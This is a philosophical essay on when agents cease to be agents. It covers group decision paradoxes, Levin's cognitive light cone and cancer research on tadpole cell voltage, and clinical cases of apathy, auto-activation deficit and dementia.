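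In *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (2003), Pettit uses an example from the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager. Three judges must decide whether a convicted man should get a retrial. The law requires one if the first trial used inadmissible evidence or if somebody forced him to confess.

| | Inadmissible evidence? | Forced confession? | Retrial? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | No | Yes |
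| Judge B | No | Yes | Yes |
| Judge C | No | No | No |
| Majority | No | No | Yes |

Each judge reasons correctly. But the court as a whole rejects both grounds for a retrial and still orders one.

This needn't be rare. The first two questions can be answered in four combinations. If each judge is equally likely to give any of them, independently of the others, the three judges can vote in 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 equally likely ways. The majorities contradict each other when one judge accepts only the first ground, another accepts only the second and the third judge accepts neither. This happens in six of the 64 ways, or about 9%. On the same assumptions, the chance of a contradiction approaches 25% as the number of judges grows.

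The court could avoid the contradiction by voting only on the two grounds and working out the verdict from the results. It would then refuse the retrial even though two of the three judges favour one, which is one reason to think that a group can have a view of its own. In 2002 List and Pettit proved that a voting rule will sometimes produce an inconsistent or incomplete set of answers if it has to work for every consistent set of individual views, give each member the same influence and treat every question in the same way. Working out the verdict from the grounds avoids this result only by treating the verdict differently from the other questions.

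### A bad agent or none?

If the court takes all three votes at face value and orders the retrial, it is unclear whether the court has acted badly or hasn't acted at all.

Korsgaard's view suggests that the court hasn't acted. She contrasts a "Constitutional Model" of the soul, in which reason and passion have different jobs, with a "Combat Model", in which they struggle for control. The three majorities seem to fit the Combat Model, because nothing connects the vote on the verdict with the votes on the grounds. If the court worked out its verdict from the votes on the grounds, it would have something like a constitution, and the verdict would come from the court as a whole.

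But if only perfectly unified agents could act, nobody could ever act badly. Ferrero mentions this as a separate worry about constitutivism, and it seems serious here, since most people hold some contradictory beliefs. Velleman had argued that an agent may fail to participate in behaviour that comes from a motive she disowns. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Alfred Mele replied that it is more plausible that she participates, but in a defective way.

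The court seems to be a defective participant too. It orders a retrial, the retrial takes place, and the judges would enforce the order if the prison ignored it, but the court can't explain the order. Pettit (2023) says that an agent is a system that acts to bring about certain goals, and lists authorising and constructing a "voice" among the elements of group agency. A spokesman for this court could not give any ground for the retrial that the court accepts, but the court could still pursue its goals.

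A contradiction does more damage when it affects the goals themselves. Ann, Ben and Carla have all wanted their chess club to meet in the library for years, but then their tastes change. Ann now prefers the pub, then the library, then the park; Ben prefers the library, then the park, then the pub; and Carla prefers the park, then the pub, then the library. Each month they vote on whether to move. From the library, Ann and Carla vote to move to the pub. From the pub, Ben and Carla vote to move to the park. From the park, Ann and Ben vote to move back to the library, and the cycle repeats for as long as they keep voting.

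The club is busier than ever, but it no longer has a meeting place that it would return to after a disturbance. Shea, in *Representation and Agency*, argues that agency should require some unity of purpose, and the club has none about where to meet. It might still be an agent in other respects, for instance if it always pays its bills. If all its decisions cycled like this, the club would not be an agent, though its three members would be.

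By contrast, a club that doesn't meet in August is more like a sleeping person. It still has its rules, members and plans for September, and an email from the secretary would start it again.

### Where the tests disagree

These cases suggest four ways to test whether a system has stopped being an agent. We could ask whether a change in its surroundings would get it to act, whether it could act again without anyone rebuilding it, whether it is still maintaining itself, or whether its pursuits fit together.

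| Case | Would a change get it to act? | Able to restart without rebuilding? | Still maintaining itself? | Do its pursuits fit together? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreamless sleeper | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Patient under anaesthetic | Not until the drug clears | Yes | Yes, with help | Yes |
| Dried-out tardigrade | Only adding water | Yes | No | Yes |
| Thermostat at its target | Yes | Yes | It never did | Yes |
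| Club that keeps moving | Yes | Yes | Only through its members | No |

The easiest test is whether the system responds, but by that test a person under anaesthesia has stopped being an agent. If an agent must keep maintaining itself, a dormant tardigrade has stopped being one too. Asking whether anyone would have to rebuild the system gives more sensible answers in both cases, although the line between unblocking a capacity and replacing it is rather vague. That question also doesn't reveal the problem with the club, where nothing has broken but the pursuits conflict. Only the test of unity reveals that problem, but it doesn't separate a sleeper from a corpse, since a corpse has no conflicting pursuits.

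A lapse in agency can be brief and easy to reverse. A thermostat with a loose wire has lost its ability to control the room's temperature, even if an electrician can fix it in a minute.

The mouse that no longer wants anything is harder to judge. It is alive and awake, it has no pursuits that could conflict, and a vet might find no damage to repair. If it could come to want something again, as a woman who has climbed Mont Blanc can take up sailing, it still has the capacity to act and only lacks a goal. Otherwise, it has stopped being an agent in any sense that requires goals, even if it still runs about.

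## Does an agent cease to exist when its range of concern shrinks?

A mouse that has lost all its desires is an extreme case. More often, an agent comes to care about less than it did. Most accounts of agency barely address this change, because a system can respond to its surroundings and keep itself alive even if its goals reach only a short way in space and time. The biologist Michael Levin considers the size of a system's goals central. In *The Computational Boundary of a "Self"* (2019), he defines an individual by the goals it can pursue, so on his account an agent becomes smaller when its goals contract.

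### The largest goal a system can pursue

Levin draws a boundary around the most distant events, in space and time, that a system can measure and tries to regulate. His diagrams plot space horizontally and time vertically, with the system in the middle. He calls the boundary a cognitive light cone because the diagrams look like those physicists use to show where a flash of light can reach.

A tick has a very small range of concern. It senses and acts on what is right next to it, and has little memory or ability to anticipate. A dog remembers a good deal, but Levin thinks nobody could get a dog to care about what will happen several miles away or in two weeks. People can plan decades ahead, and a few are working on space travel because the sun will not last forever.

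Levin uses "goal" in the undemanding sense, so he can put a cell, an animal and a computer program on the same diagram. He also thinks that one body contains many nested agents, each with its own light cone.

These boundaries can grow or shrink during a lifetime. But if the boundary defines the agent, it is unclear whether an agent with a smaller boundary is the old one made smaller or a different one. The woman who gives up her bakery and her Italian but keeps her orchard is plainly the same person, but the question is much harder to answer for cells.

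### Stress, care and reach

*Biology, Buddhism, and AI* (Doctor, Witkowski and colleagues, 2022), which Levin co-wrote, develops this idea using Buddhist thought. It defines stress as the gap between current and optimal conditions, and suggests the term as a translation of *duḥkha*, the Sanskrit word usually translated as "suffering". Care is concern for relieving stress, and intelligence is the capacity to identify stress and seek relief. These definitions don't require feelings. Under them, a thermostat set to 20°C in a room at 16°C has a stress of 4°, and cares about the temperature in the sense that it spends energy changing it.

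Levin's 2019 boundary combined what a system can sense and affect with what it tries to achieve. Doctor and colleagues separate the two. The physical light cone contains the states a system could reach from its current state, and the care light cone contains the states that matter to it. In their chess example, a player with no rooks or queen left may still hope for a checkmate that requires them. She may also be able to reach a winning position but not aim for it because it is too many moves ahead for her to see.

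A heating controller is an example of a system whose care and reach can differ. It serves ten rooms, each with a thermometer, a heater and a target of 20°C. On a cold morning, all ten rooms are at 17°C.

| What somebody does to the controller | Rooms it can heat | Rooms with a target | Total error | What it then does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 10 | 30° | Heats ten rooms |
| Deletes nine targets | 10 | 1 | 3° | Heats one room |
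| Deletes all ten targets | 10 | 0 | None | Nothing |
| Unplugs all ten heaters | 0 | 10 | 30° | Sends commands that have no effect |

Cutting the controller's rooms from ten to one removes nine tenths of its range of concern, but the controller still regulates the remaining room as well as before. If it was an agent before, it still is. Deleting its last target, however, leaves it with nothing to pursue. Like the mouse without desires, it may still be an agent if it can take on a new goal.

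The controller without targets has no stress, and neither does a controller whose ten rooms are all at their 20°C targets. Someone who measured only stress could not tell a system with no goals from one that has met all its goals.

Losing all reach is a different problem. *The Contingencies of Physical Embodiment Allow for Open-Endedness and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, 2025) discusses terminal states such as death, in which an agent's senses and means of action no longer work, so it has no influence over the future. But a system can have no influence without being in a terminal state. The controller with unplugged heaters can't warm any rooms, yet it will start again as soon as somebody plugs them in.

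### Shrinking to a point

Doctor and colleagues claim that goals cease to exist when the care light cone shrinks to a point or grows to cover every possible state. They are more cautious about agency, saying only that a system that cares about nothing may no longer be an agent.

A system with a single target can still have a goal. A thermostat has one target temperature, and its goal is unmet whenever the room is at any other. The claim that goals disappear when concern shrinks to a point makes more sense if "a point" means here and now, with no extent in space or time. A system that cared only about the present instant could do nothing about it, because every action takes effect later.

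A system would lose its goals slightly before that point. Suppose it needs one second to sense a change and act on it. If it cared only about the next half-second, nothing it did could affect anything it cared about. The limit therefore depends on the system's speed, so a fast system can have a very short horizon and still be an agent.

An agent's range of concern would have to shrink a great deal before the agent ceased to exist. If the woman's ten-year plan for her orchard were halved in length thirty times, she would still be looking about 0.3 seconds ahead, roughly how long a person takes to press a button when a light comes on. The orchard and nearly everything else would have fallen outside her range of concern long before, but she could still snatch her hand away from a wasp.

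### Caring about everything

It is less clear why goals should disappear when care has no limits. The Bodhisattva, whom Doctor and colleagues hold up as a model, is a counterexample. In Mahāyāna Buddhism, a Bodhisattva is someone who vows to achieve awakening for the sake of all sentient beings, wherever and whenever they live. Doctor and colleagues draw the new Bodhisattva as an ordinary physical light cone inside a boundless sphere of care. They also say that a Bodhisattva has infinite goals, which can't be right if unlimited care eliminates goals.

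A utility function can cover every possible outcome and still rank some above others. A Bodhisattva certainly prefers beings to flourish, and the perfect chess player in the paper's example would see every possible position and still want to win. Perhaps the paper's claim is that somebody who cared about every state equally would have no reason to prefer one to another, which is true but describes indifference.

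Caring about a thing doesn't make it part of whoever cares. A woman who cares about her orchard is still separate from the trees she prunes. So even if an agent's care light cone covered everything, there would still be things outside the agent for it to act on. Calling the care light cone a "self" can obscure this, because a self that covered everything would have nothing outside it to act on.

The most promising repair is to distinguish what an agent cares about from what it can affect. Doctor and colleagues say that without a limited physical light cone, a Bodhisattva would be "pure perfection". An agent that could bring about anything at once would never face a gap between how things are and how they should be, so it would have no stress and nothing left to do. Unlimited power might therefore put an end to goals. Unlimited care combined with ordinary human power would instead leave the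 Bodhisattva with more to do than anyone could finish.

Levin's earlier paper doesn't have this problem. It sets no upper limit on a cognitive light cone, and suggests that Buddhahood may be a name for a very large one. It does warn that cells can share too much information. If they share everything with their neighbours, they become what Levin calls a soup, whose parts are too similar to do different jobs. Individual cells could then stop being agents by merging, even though none of their goals had shrunk.

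### Cancer as a smaller self

Levin's main example of a shrinking agent is cancer. The cells in most tissues are joined by gap junctions, channels that let charged particles and small molecules pass directly between cells. If an injury raises the calcium level in one cell, some of the calcium may spread to its neighbour. Doctor and colleagues point out that nothing about the calcium shows where it came from, so the neighbour reacts as if the injury were its own. Levin thinks this is how cells come to work toward something much larger than themselves, such as a limb of the right length.

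A cell that closes its gap junctions stops receiving these signals. On Levin's account, its boundary shrinks from the whole body to its own surface, and it treats the rest of the body as its surroundings. It multiplies and moves to wherever conditions are best, much as its single-celled ancestors did. Its time horizon shrinks too. Healthy tissue maintains a body for up to a century, whereas a cancer may kill its host, and so itself, within a year. Levin says the cancer cell is no more selfish than a healthy one and only serves a smaller self.

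If this is right, restoring communication should turn some cancer cells back into normal ones, and disrupting it should be able to cause cancer without damage to genes. Levin and others have tested these predictions in tadpoles.

### Changing the voltage of tadpole cells

A cell's interior normally has a negative voltage relative to the outside. The 2022 review *Bioelectric Dysregulation in Cancer Initiation, Promotion, and Progression* gives about −60 millivolts for normal human breast cells and −13 for breast cancer cells taken from patients. This difference may help to cause cancer or may only accompany it.

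Chernet and Levin (2014), in *Transmembrane voltage potential of somatic cells controls oncogene-mediated tumorigenesis at long-range*, injected one cell of 16-cell frog embryos with the genetic instructions for a cancer-causing protein, which produces tumour-like growths in up to half of embryos. In some embryos they also injected a different cell, some way from where the growth would form, with instructions for a potassium channel that makes the voltage more negative. The channel reduced the number of embryos with growths by 29% for one cancer-causing gene and by 35% or 39% for another (the paper gives both figures). For a third gene, putting the embryos in salty water that also made their cells more negative reduced the number by 37.5%. Each comparison used between 225 and 349 embryos.

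These effects are substantial but far from a cure. If 50 embryos in 100 had growths without the treatment, a 35% fall would leave about 33 with growths. Strikingly, many of the embryos without growths still had the cancer-causing protein.

In *Use of genetically encoded, light-gated ion translocators to control tumorigenesis*, Chernet, Adams and colleagues (2016) controlled the voltage with light. They injected embryos with a mutated human gene, *KRAS*, and instructions for a protein that makes the cell more negative when light falls on it. Twenty-four hours of flashing light, starting before any growths appeared, reduced the number of affected embryos by 32% with one protein and 31% with another. In a further experiment, they waited until growths had formed before using the light. Growths then returned to normal in 31% more of the embryos that received light than of those that did not. This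 fits Levin's view that the change is reversible.

Changing cells' voltage can also produce tumour-like behaviour. If researchers make the voltage of certain "instructor" cells in a tadpole less negative, its pigment cells multiply, grow long branches and invade other tissues, as they do in melanoma, even without a cancer-causing gene. *Universal multilayer network embedding reveals a causal link between GABA neurotransmitter and cancer* (2025) reports a similar change after exposure to muscimol, a drug that acts on GABA receptors.

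### Have the cells really been cut off?

The pigment cells are hard to reconcile with the idea that cancer begins when a cell leaves the group. According to *Collective intelligence* (2024), a tadpole's pigment cells either all change or all stay normal. *Discovering novel phenotypes with automatically inferred dynamic models* (2017) describes the same all-or-none pattern, although it also reports a partial conversion. Cells that change together still seem to be receiving common signals.

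A more direct test gave the opposite result from what Levin's account would suggest. Chernet, Fields and Levin (2015), in *Long-range gap junctional signaling controls oncogene-mediated tumorigenesis in Xenopus laevis embryos*, disrupted gap junctions in embryos with the mutated *KRAS* gene. Fewer embryos developed tumours, whether the disruption was inside the tumour, in distant tissue or between the two, and distant disruption had the strongest effect. If isolation made cells cancerous, cutting tumour cells off from their neighbours should have produced more tumours. A defender could plausibly say that gap junctions carry harmful signals as well as helpful ones, but then it matters which signals a cell receives, not just how many.

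Chemistry could also explain the effects of voltage. In the 2014 experiments, Chernet and Levin blocked several possible pathways one at a time, and the clearest result came from blocking an enzyme that helps control which genes are active. Butyrate, a substance that some bacteria make, inhibits this enzyme and can slow cell division. Antibiotics aimed at those bacteria increased the number of embryos with growths by 26% to 32%. Chernet and Levin suggest that voltage affects where the bacteria gather and so how much butyrate reaches a developing tumour, though they could not track butyrate inside the embryo. If they are right, the treatment may have worked by slowing cell division, without giving any cell a larger goal.

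A less negative voltage doesn't always lead to cancer either. In flatworms that researchers had cut in two, it produced extra heads, as *The Bioelectric Code* (2018) recounts.

The usual explanation of cancer is that mutations remove the controls on cell division, and the cells that divide most then leave the most descendants. *High frequency of melanoma in cdkn2b-/-/tp53-/- Xenopus tropicalis* (2024) reports that frogs lacking two genes involved in those controls often develop melanoma. Even the tadpole experiments on voltage mostly began by adding a cancer-causing gene. On this explanation, a tumour can spread without any of its cells having the goal of spreading. When a drug stops working, it is often because resistant cells have outlived the rest, not because any one cell has found a way round the drug.

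The two explanations are compatible, because a mutation might cause a cell to stop responding to its neighbours. The tadpole experiments show that the voltage of cells, including distant ones, affects whether tumours form, but none of them measured how far any cell's concerns extended.

### A simulated embryo

Shreesha and Levin (2024), in *Stress sharing as cognitive glue for collective intelligences*, tried to measure this in a computer simulation. Their simulated embryo is a 30-by-30 grid of black and white cells that start out scrambled and have to form a smiling face. A cell is stressed if it is the wrong colour for its square. Stressed cells move towards places that need their colour, but cells that are already in the right place block the way. In one version, a stressed cell can pass its stress on to the cells blocking it, which then let the stressed cell through.

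Shreesha and Levin ran an evolutionary program in which the best tenth of the embryos in each generation produced the next generation. Embryos that shared stress could form a perfect face after about 400 generations. After 1,000 generations, embryos whose cells could move but not share stress had a fitness of 0.91 out of 1, lower than the 0.975 reached by embryos whose cells couldn't move at all. Movement without sharing helped at first, but then the population came to rely on it and the embryos' genes hardly improved.

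They then took one embryo of each mobile kind and recorded the greatest distance at which a cell displaced another.

| | At the first step | When it reached zero | Why it reached zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| With stress sharing | 30 squares | Step 85 | The face was finished |
| Without stress sharing | 5 squares | Step 10 | The cells were stuck |

The distance at which one cell displaces another is a measure of reach. Shreesha and Levin treat it as the size of the cognitive light cone, and conclude that sharing stress enlarges the cone. But in both versions, a cell is stressed in the first place by the colour of its own square, so sharing lets it affect cells farther away without giving it a larger target.

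The two embryos also had a radius of zero for different reasons. One had finished its face and had nothing left to correct, like a thermostat in a room already at its set temperature. The other still had much to correct but couldn't do so. Both still had a target, so a radius of zero is not evidence that an agent has disappeared.

Shreesha and Levin also suggest that a healthy adult body has a very small light cone, because it has finished building itself and only needs local repairs. If so, healthy adult tissue and a cancer could both have a small range of concern, and we could not tell them apart by its size alone.

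### Who loses what?

The cancer cell is still an agent, at least on any account that counts bacteria as agents. It takes in food, repairs its membrane and responds to its surroundings. It may even have become more of an individual, since a cell that can settle in a new part of the body does better on Bourrat and Barron's relocation test than a long motor neuron.

The cell probably never had the larger goal. Cells in the lining of the gut live for only a few days, so none of them can have been working to keep a body going for a century. Levin himself says that such long time scales belong to the group and not to its cells. And if agents can exist inside one another, as he believes, the cell had its own small range of concern all along. We can then say that the tissue lost a part which carried on by itself, without saying that anything shrank from the size of a body to the size of a cell.

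Whether a tissue remains an agent depends on how many of its cells stop cooperating. A liver with a few cancerous cells still regrows after an injury. If most of its cells stopped cooperating, it might no longer restore its shape or size. It would then have stopped being an agent with respect to those goals, even though all its cells were alive and active. The patient may still be an agent, able to make plans for the next year.

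The heating controller can lose its agency in the same way. Suppose it also keeps the whole building's fuel bill below a limit by letting some rooms cool a little when others need more heat. The owner then replaces it with ten separate thermostats. Each thermostat keeps its room at 20°C, so checking the rooms one by one would reveal no loss, but nothing in the building now works to limit the fuel bill.

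Levin also mentions that some biologists regard a tumour as an organ of its own, which can take control of other kinds of cell. Some tumours, called teratomas, contain well-formed teeth and hair. If a tumour has goals on the scale of an organ's, the body has lost some of its cells to a competing agent, and those cells have not gone back to living like bacteria.

### Is a wider range more agency?

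Levin says that the size and shape of the boundary around an agent's concerns show how sophisticated the agent is. That is reasonable for ticks and dogs, but range of concern is a poor guide to how much of an agent something is. A man trying to free a child from a burning car is concerned with a few metres and the next two minutes. Another man signs a petition about the climate in 2100 and soon forgets about it. If the petition counts, his range of concern is much wider, but hardly anybody would say that he was acting more fully as an agent than the first man. Range doesn't measure how strongly an agent pursues its goal, which can weaken while the range stays the same, as when a mouse gradually loses interest in cheese a few steps away.

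It isn't always possible to say which of two ranges is wider. A pilot thinking only about tonight's 6,000-kilometre flight has concerns that extend further in space, but less far in time, than those of a gardener planning ten years ahead for a plot 50 metres long. Physicists can use the fixed speed of light to compare distances with times, but there is no agreed way to convert kilometres of concern into years. Doctor and colleagues also allow for ranges with irregular shapes, such as those of a "historian" concerned mainly with the past and a "futurist" concerned mainly with the future, which makes comparison harder still.

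The Bodhisattva vow raises a different difficulty. Doctor and colleagues say that a person's range of care becomes infinite as soon as she takes the vow, but they accept that in many ways she will carry on as before. If range means what she works to affect, it has grown only if she starts doing something new. If a sincere promise is enough, her range can become infinite even though her abilities haven't changed and her behavior has changed little.

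Doctor and colleagues don't rank agents by range alone. They compare the Bodhisattva with Māra, a demon in Buddhist scripture who wants to prevent every being from awakening. His concerns are as wide as the Bodhisattva's, but they rank him lower because keeping everyone as they are takes less measuring and changing than helping them all to flourish. They seem to be judging how much work a goal involves, which can be a great deal even when the goal isn't far away.

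Levin (2024), in *The Multiscale Wisdom of the Body*, uses a newer scale that arranges systems by what it takes to change their behaviour. The simplest systems have to be rewired, a thermostat needs only a new setting, and a dog can be trained. Systems that handle symbols and can change their own goals are at the far end. This scale doesn't directly involve distance or time. A woman who never thought past lunchtime would have a shorter horizon than many dogs, but a friend could still change her mind about where to eat by telling her that the café had closed.

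## Do people who lose initiative or lasting concerns stop being agents?

Damage to a small region deep in the brain can leave someone awake, intelligent and able to walk and talk, but rarely setting out to do anything. Someone with dementia may still want tea and a walk but lose track of the plans and commitments that made up their life. Both people now try to change much less than they used to, and on some accounts that makes it doubtful that they are still agents.

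### Awake with nothing to do

Doctors use the word "apathy" for a wide range of conditions. *Neuropsychiatric disorders in Parkinson’s disease* defines it as a persistent drop in goal-directed activity from the patient's previous level, and estimates that about 40% of people with Parkinson's have it. In akinetic mutism, which is far more severe, the patient is awake and not paralysed but barely moves or speaks. *A Case of Bilateral Globus Pallidus Infarction Onset With Mental Disorder* describes someone who developed akinetic mutism after strokes on both sides of the brain, without the movement problems such strokes usually cause.

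In 1981 the French neurologist Dominique Laplane described a condition that lies between these two. He and Bruno Dubois later called it auto-activation deficit. It usually follows damage to both sides of the basal ganglia, clusters of nerve cells that help select and start movements. A wasp sting caused the damage in Laplane's first patient, and carbon monoxide caused it in his second.

Baars (2002), in *Understanding Consciousness & The Brain*, writes that people who lose initiative after brain damage have "too much peace of mind". Habib (2004), in *Athymhormia and Disorders of Motivation in Basal Ganglia Disease*, describes a 60-year-old professor who used to start work at three in the morning. After several tiny strokes, he would sit silently opposite his neurologist until asked a question, which he answered briefly and sensibly. When asked what he had been thinking about, he always said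 he had been thinking of nothing. His memory was intact and he didn't seem depressed. He still did some teaching, but said he did it only as a routine. He stayed like this for more than seven years. A retired police officer with similar damage never asked for food, even after 24 hours without any, and ate dishes he used to dislike as contentedly as his favourites.

People who lose initiative still notice what is happening to them. Scientific American's *Drowning Mr. M* describes a young woman whose parents had left her in the shade on a beach. She felt the heat as the sun moved round, but she stayed where she was and was badly burned. The article also describes a man with a tumour pressing on his basal ganglia, who dived into his pool, took a few strokes, stopped and sank. He realised that he was drowning and knew that a few kicks would save him, but he made them only when he saw his daughter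 diving in.

As long as somebody keeps prompting them, most of these patients can do complicated things as well as before, such as getting dressed, taking showers and passing intelligence tests. A former travelling salesman with damage to the thalamus, which belongs to the same brain circuit, got up and dressed when the hospital staff encouraged him, and then went back to bed. Habib adds that prompting sometimes fails.

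### Squeezing for money

Someone who never starts anything might be indifferent to results, or might be unable to make the effort. *Disconnecting force from money* (Schmidt et al., 2008) tested for both by comparing 13 patients with auto-activation deficit to 13 people with Parkinson's who were not taking medication. In one task, the experimenters told them how hard to squeeze a hand grip. In the other, the amount of money they could win depended on how hard they squeezed. Sensors measured their skin's electrical conductance, which changes with sweating and so roughly indicates emotional arousal.

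The two groups squeezed equally well when told to, and their skin responded similarly to the sums of money. But only the people with Parkinson's squeezed harder when more money was at stake. *How the brain translates money into force* (Pessiglione and colleagues, 2007) found that healthy people do this even when they can't report how much they stand to win.

The patients with auto-activation deficit had working muscles, and their bodies reacted differently to small and large prizes, but this reaction no longer affected how hard they squeezed. This is awkward for accounts on which an agent must represent its goals, because something in these patients still seems to represent the money but no longer drives what they do. The evidence is indirect, though, since sweating shows that a sum of money has registered, not that the patient wants it.

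### A man at the traffic lights

*Dopamine reverses reward insensitivity in apathy following globus pallidus lesions* (Adam, Leff and colleagues, 2013) describes KD, a 41-year-old man who had strokes in the globus pallidus, part of the basal ganglia, on both sides of the brain. He had been outgoing, but after the strokes he spent most of the day at home waiting for his flatmates to come back and cook. He had lost his job and hadn't got round to claiming unemployment benefit. After moving, he never set up his music system because he "couldn't be bothered". His intelligence was normal and he wasn't depressed. He scored 8 out of 12 on a scale measuring loss of initiative and interest, where any score above 4 is abnormal.

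In the main task, KD watched a red light turn amber and then green, and had to move his eyes to a target after it turned green. The prize shrank with every millisecond of delay:

prize in pence = 150 × e^(−*t*/100),

where *t* is the number of milliseconds since the light turned green. People who wait for green typically take about 280 milliseconds, which earns them 9p. Someone who guesses when the light will change can move much sooner. A move 63 milliseconds after green, which was typical of successful guesses, earns 80p. A guess that comes before green costs 10p. If half of a player's guesses come too soon, she makes about 35p per guess on average, so guessing is well worth the risk.

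In a second task, a target appeared on the left or the right, and only one side paid. Healthy people were slightly faster to look towards the side that paid.

| | Early moves at the lights | Average winnings per trial | Head start for the side that paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy volunteers | 42% | 18p | 13 ms |
| KD before treatment | 8% | 14p | 1 ms |
| KD after months on levodopa | 33% | 23p | 36 ms |
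| KD after stopping levodopa | Back to the earlier level | 14p | Not significant |
| KD on ropinirole | 45% | 27p | 25 ms |

The brain converts the drug levodopa into dopamine, a chemical that carries signals about reward and effort. Levodopa worked quickly. An hour after his first dose, KD made early moves in 14% of the first 100 trials and 43% of the last 100. The same dose had no significant effect on 12 healthy volunteers. Ropinirole, which acts directly on the brain's dopamine receptors, helped him more in daily life. He talked more freely, took an interest in his surroundings and found a job, and his apathy score fell to 4.

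Practice can't explain these results, because most of the gains disappeared when KD stopped taking levodopa. He might have avoided guessing at the lights because he disliked risk, but the second task involved no risk and he was indifferent to reward there too. The study didn't compare the drugs with a placebo in KD himself, so his hope that they would work may have helped him find a job. It is harder to see how that hope could have made him look faster towards whichever side was rewarded.

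We can't infer from one patient how apathy works in general, and there is evidence that it works in more than one way. Suppose a woman values lunch at a restaurant on a hill at 6 points, and the effort of the climb subtracts 4. She goes because she gains 2 points. She would stay at home if she valued lunch at only 3 points, or if the climb subtracted 8. Chong, Bonnelle and colleagues (2017), in *Dissociation of reward and effort sensitivity in methcathinone‐induced Parkinsonism*, found the first pattern in people whose basal ganglia a drug had damaged. They responded less to rewards than other people did but were normally sensitive to effort. *Apathy in older adults is associated with selective overweighting of effort* reports something like the second pattern, in which effort counts for more, in choices between everyday activities.

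In either case, the woman who stays at home pursues her goals less strongly, but she is still an agent, because she still weighs lunch against the climb and would go out for a good enough lunch. The police officer's condition was worse, because he seemed to have no plans or preferences left to weigh.

### Lost, blocked or supplied by others?

KD's recovery suggests that the strokes had blocked his capacity to act on his own initiative without destroying it. Nobody repaired the damage, and an hour is too short a time to learn to want things again. He also became recognisably himself again, since he had been sociable and had held a job before the strokes. But his recovery is not quite like an anaesthetic wearing off, because he has to keep taking the drug. He is more like a short-sighted woman who can read only with her glasses on, and most people would say that she can read.

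The case of LD, a 26-year-old kitchen aide, is less clear. Riveros, Bakchine and colleagues (2019) report in *Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation* that his circulation failed after a heroin overdose and that he woke from a 15-day coma with no initiative at all. Levodopa didn't help, even at 750 milligrams a day. Three years later he was choosing films to watch, going shopping and dreaming again. His scores for loss of drive and emotional indifference had improved by about 75% since the fifteenth month, though he still had trouble with memory and complex plans. Riveros and colleagues think the regions most important for motivation had been damaged but not died. If those regions had to heal before LD could start things for himself, he had really lost that capacity for a time. Even then he could speak louder when asked, so he hadn't lost every kind of agency.

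Patients who act only when prompted can still be agents, even if they are perhaps carrying out other people's goals. When Mr M's wife tells him to come to dinner, she supplies the goal, but he finds his way to the table and manages his knife and fork himself. In Frankfurt's example of the spider, by contrast, a boy moves the spider's legs with strings. It matters little that Mr M's goal came from his wife, since the night watchman gets many of his goals from his employer.

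The pool incident doesn't fit this explanation anyway. Mr M's daughter gave him no instructions. Seeing her was enough, and the goal of reaching the surface was presumably his own. Something similar happens in Parkinson's disease. Timpe, in *Agency and Disability*, describes how patients find it much easier to move at somebody's command than on their own initiative, and how a fire alarm can get a patient to move almost normally for a minute or so. The alarm helps patients act on a goal they already have, which is to stay alive.

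Most of these patients therefore seem to have kept the ability to pursue a goal but lost much of the ability to start. This is a serious loss on accounts that require an agent to start things for itself, such as Potter and Mitchell's. The woman on the beach was too hot and could feel it, unlike a thermostat that is idle because the room is warm enough. Yet a word from her parents would have been enough to get her to move. If she stopped being an agent when they walked away, she would have become one again each time somebody spoke to her. It makes more sense to say that she was an agent throughout but needed other people to exercise her agency. Timpe concludes more generally that everyone's agency depends partly on their surroundings.

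### Caring without a life story

Dementia can also cause apathy. Morris, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Amotivation associated with altered latent effort‐based decision‐making processes*, describe loss of motivation as a prominent feature of both Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease. But many people with Alzheimer's still want things, and philosophers have asked whether these people can still care about anything in the fullest sense.

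Harry Frankfurt thought that caring about something took more than wanting it. In his 1982 essay *The Importance of What We Care About*, he wrote that a person who cares about a thing identifies with it, so that she gains when it does well and loses when it does badly. A desire can be momentary, but caring has to last because it means guiding what one does over time. In later work he added that people who care about something want to go on wanting it. A woman who loses her craving for cake may be glad, but if she cares about her orchard and finds she is losing interest in it, she will try to get her interest back.

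Suppose this woman develops Alzheimer's. Every morning she asks whether anyone has watered the apple trees, and she never remembers asking before. Her concern has lasted, although she no longer knows how long she has had it. That seems to be enough for Frankfurt's earlier account but may not be for his later one, because she could hardly work to keep up an interest if she couldn't notice it fading.

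In *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, Jaworska (1999) argued that many patients like her can still value things. On her account, someone who values a thing thinks it would be a mistake to stop wanting it, and often judges herself by how well she lives up to it. Neither requires remembering one's past or seeing one's life as a whole. One of Jaworska's examples was Dr B, a patient whom the psychologist Steven Sabat had studied. Dr B took great pride in helping with Sabat's research and thought much less of the games at his day centre. Jaworska also drew on neuroscience. Early in the disease, Alzheimer's usually damages the parts of the brain that form new memories, but a patient may still be able to value things at that stage.

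She held that the core of autonomy is having principles to guide one's actions, and that other people can help work out the means. This makes the woman with the apple trees almost the opposite of Mr M. She knows what she wants done but needs someone else to find the watering can, while he could manage dinner by himself once his wife had got him started.

Hirsch (2023) is more cautious and credits some such patients with "pre-forms" of autonomy. These express what is important to a person, so they are more than desires, but they do not meet the usual requirements for autonomy. The two views may have similar practical effects, since both give carers a reason to find out what a patient values as well as what keeps her comfortable. *Rethinking autonomy in Alzheimer's disease* criticises a Chilean law that restricts the legal rights of people with dementia, because the law seems to ignore such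 differences among them.

A patient may eventually lose even the ability to value things. If she still reaches for a cup and pushes away a spoon, she is an agent in the same minimal sense as a cat.

### Earlier wishes and present ones

These disagreements matter most when a patient's present wishes conflict with instructions she gave while well. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished experiential interests, such as enjoying music or being free of pain, from critical interests, which concern what makes a person's life good as a whole. He discussed Margo, a real Alzheimer's patient who was cheerful, turned the pages of mystery novels without following the story and loved peanut butter and jelly sandwiches. Dworkin imagined that years earlier she had signed a document refusing life-saving treatment if she ever developed dementia. He argued that treating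 her would then violate her autonomy and go against her critical interests, however much she was enjoying herself. He thought that people with serious dementia could no longer form critical interests or exercise autonomy, so their earlier interests and choices still applied.

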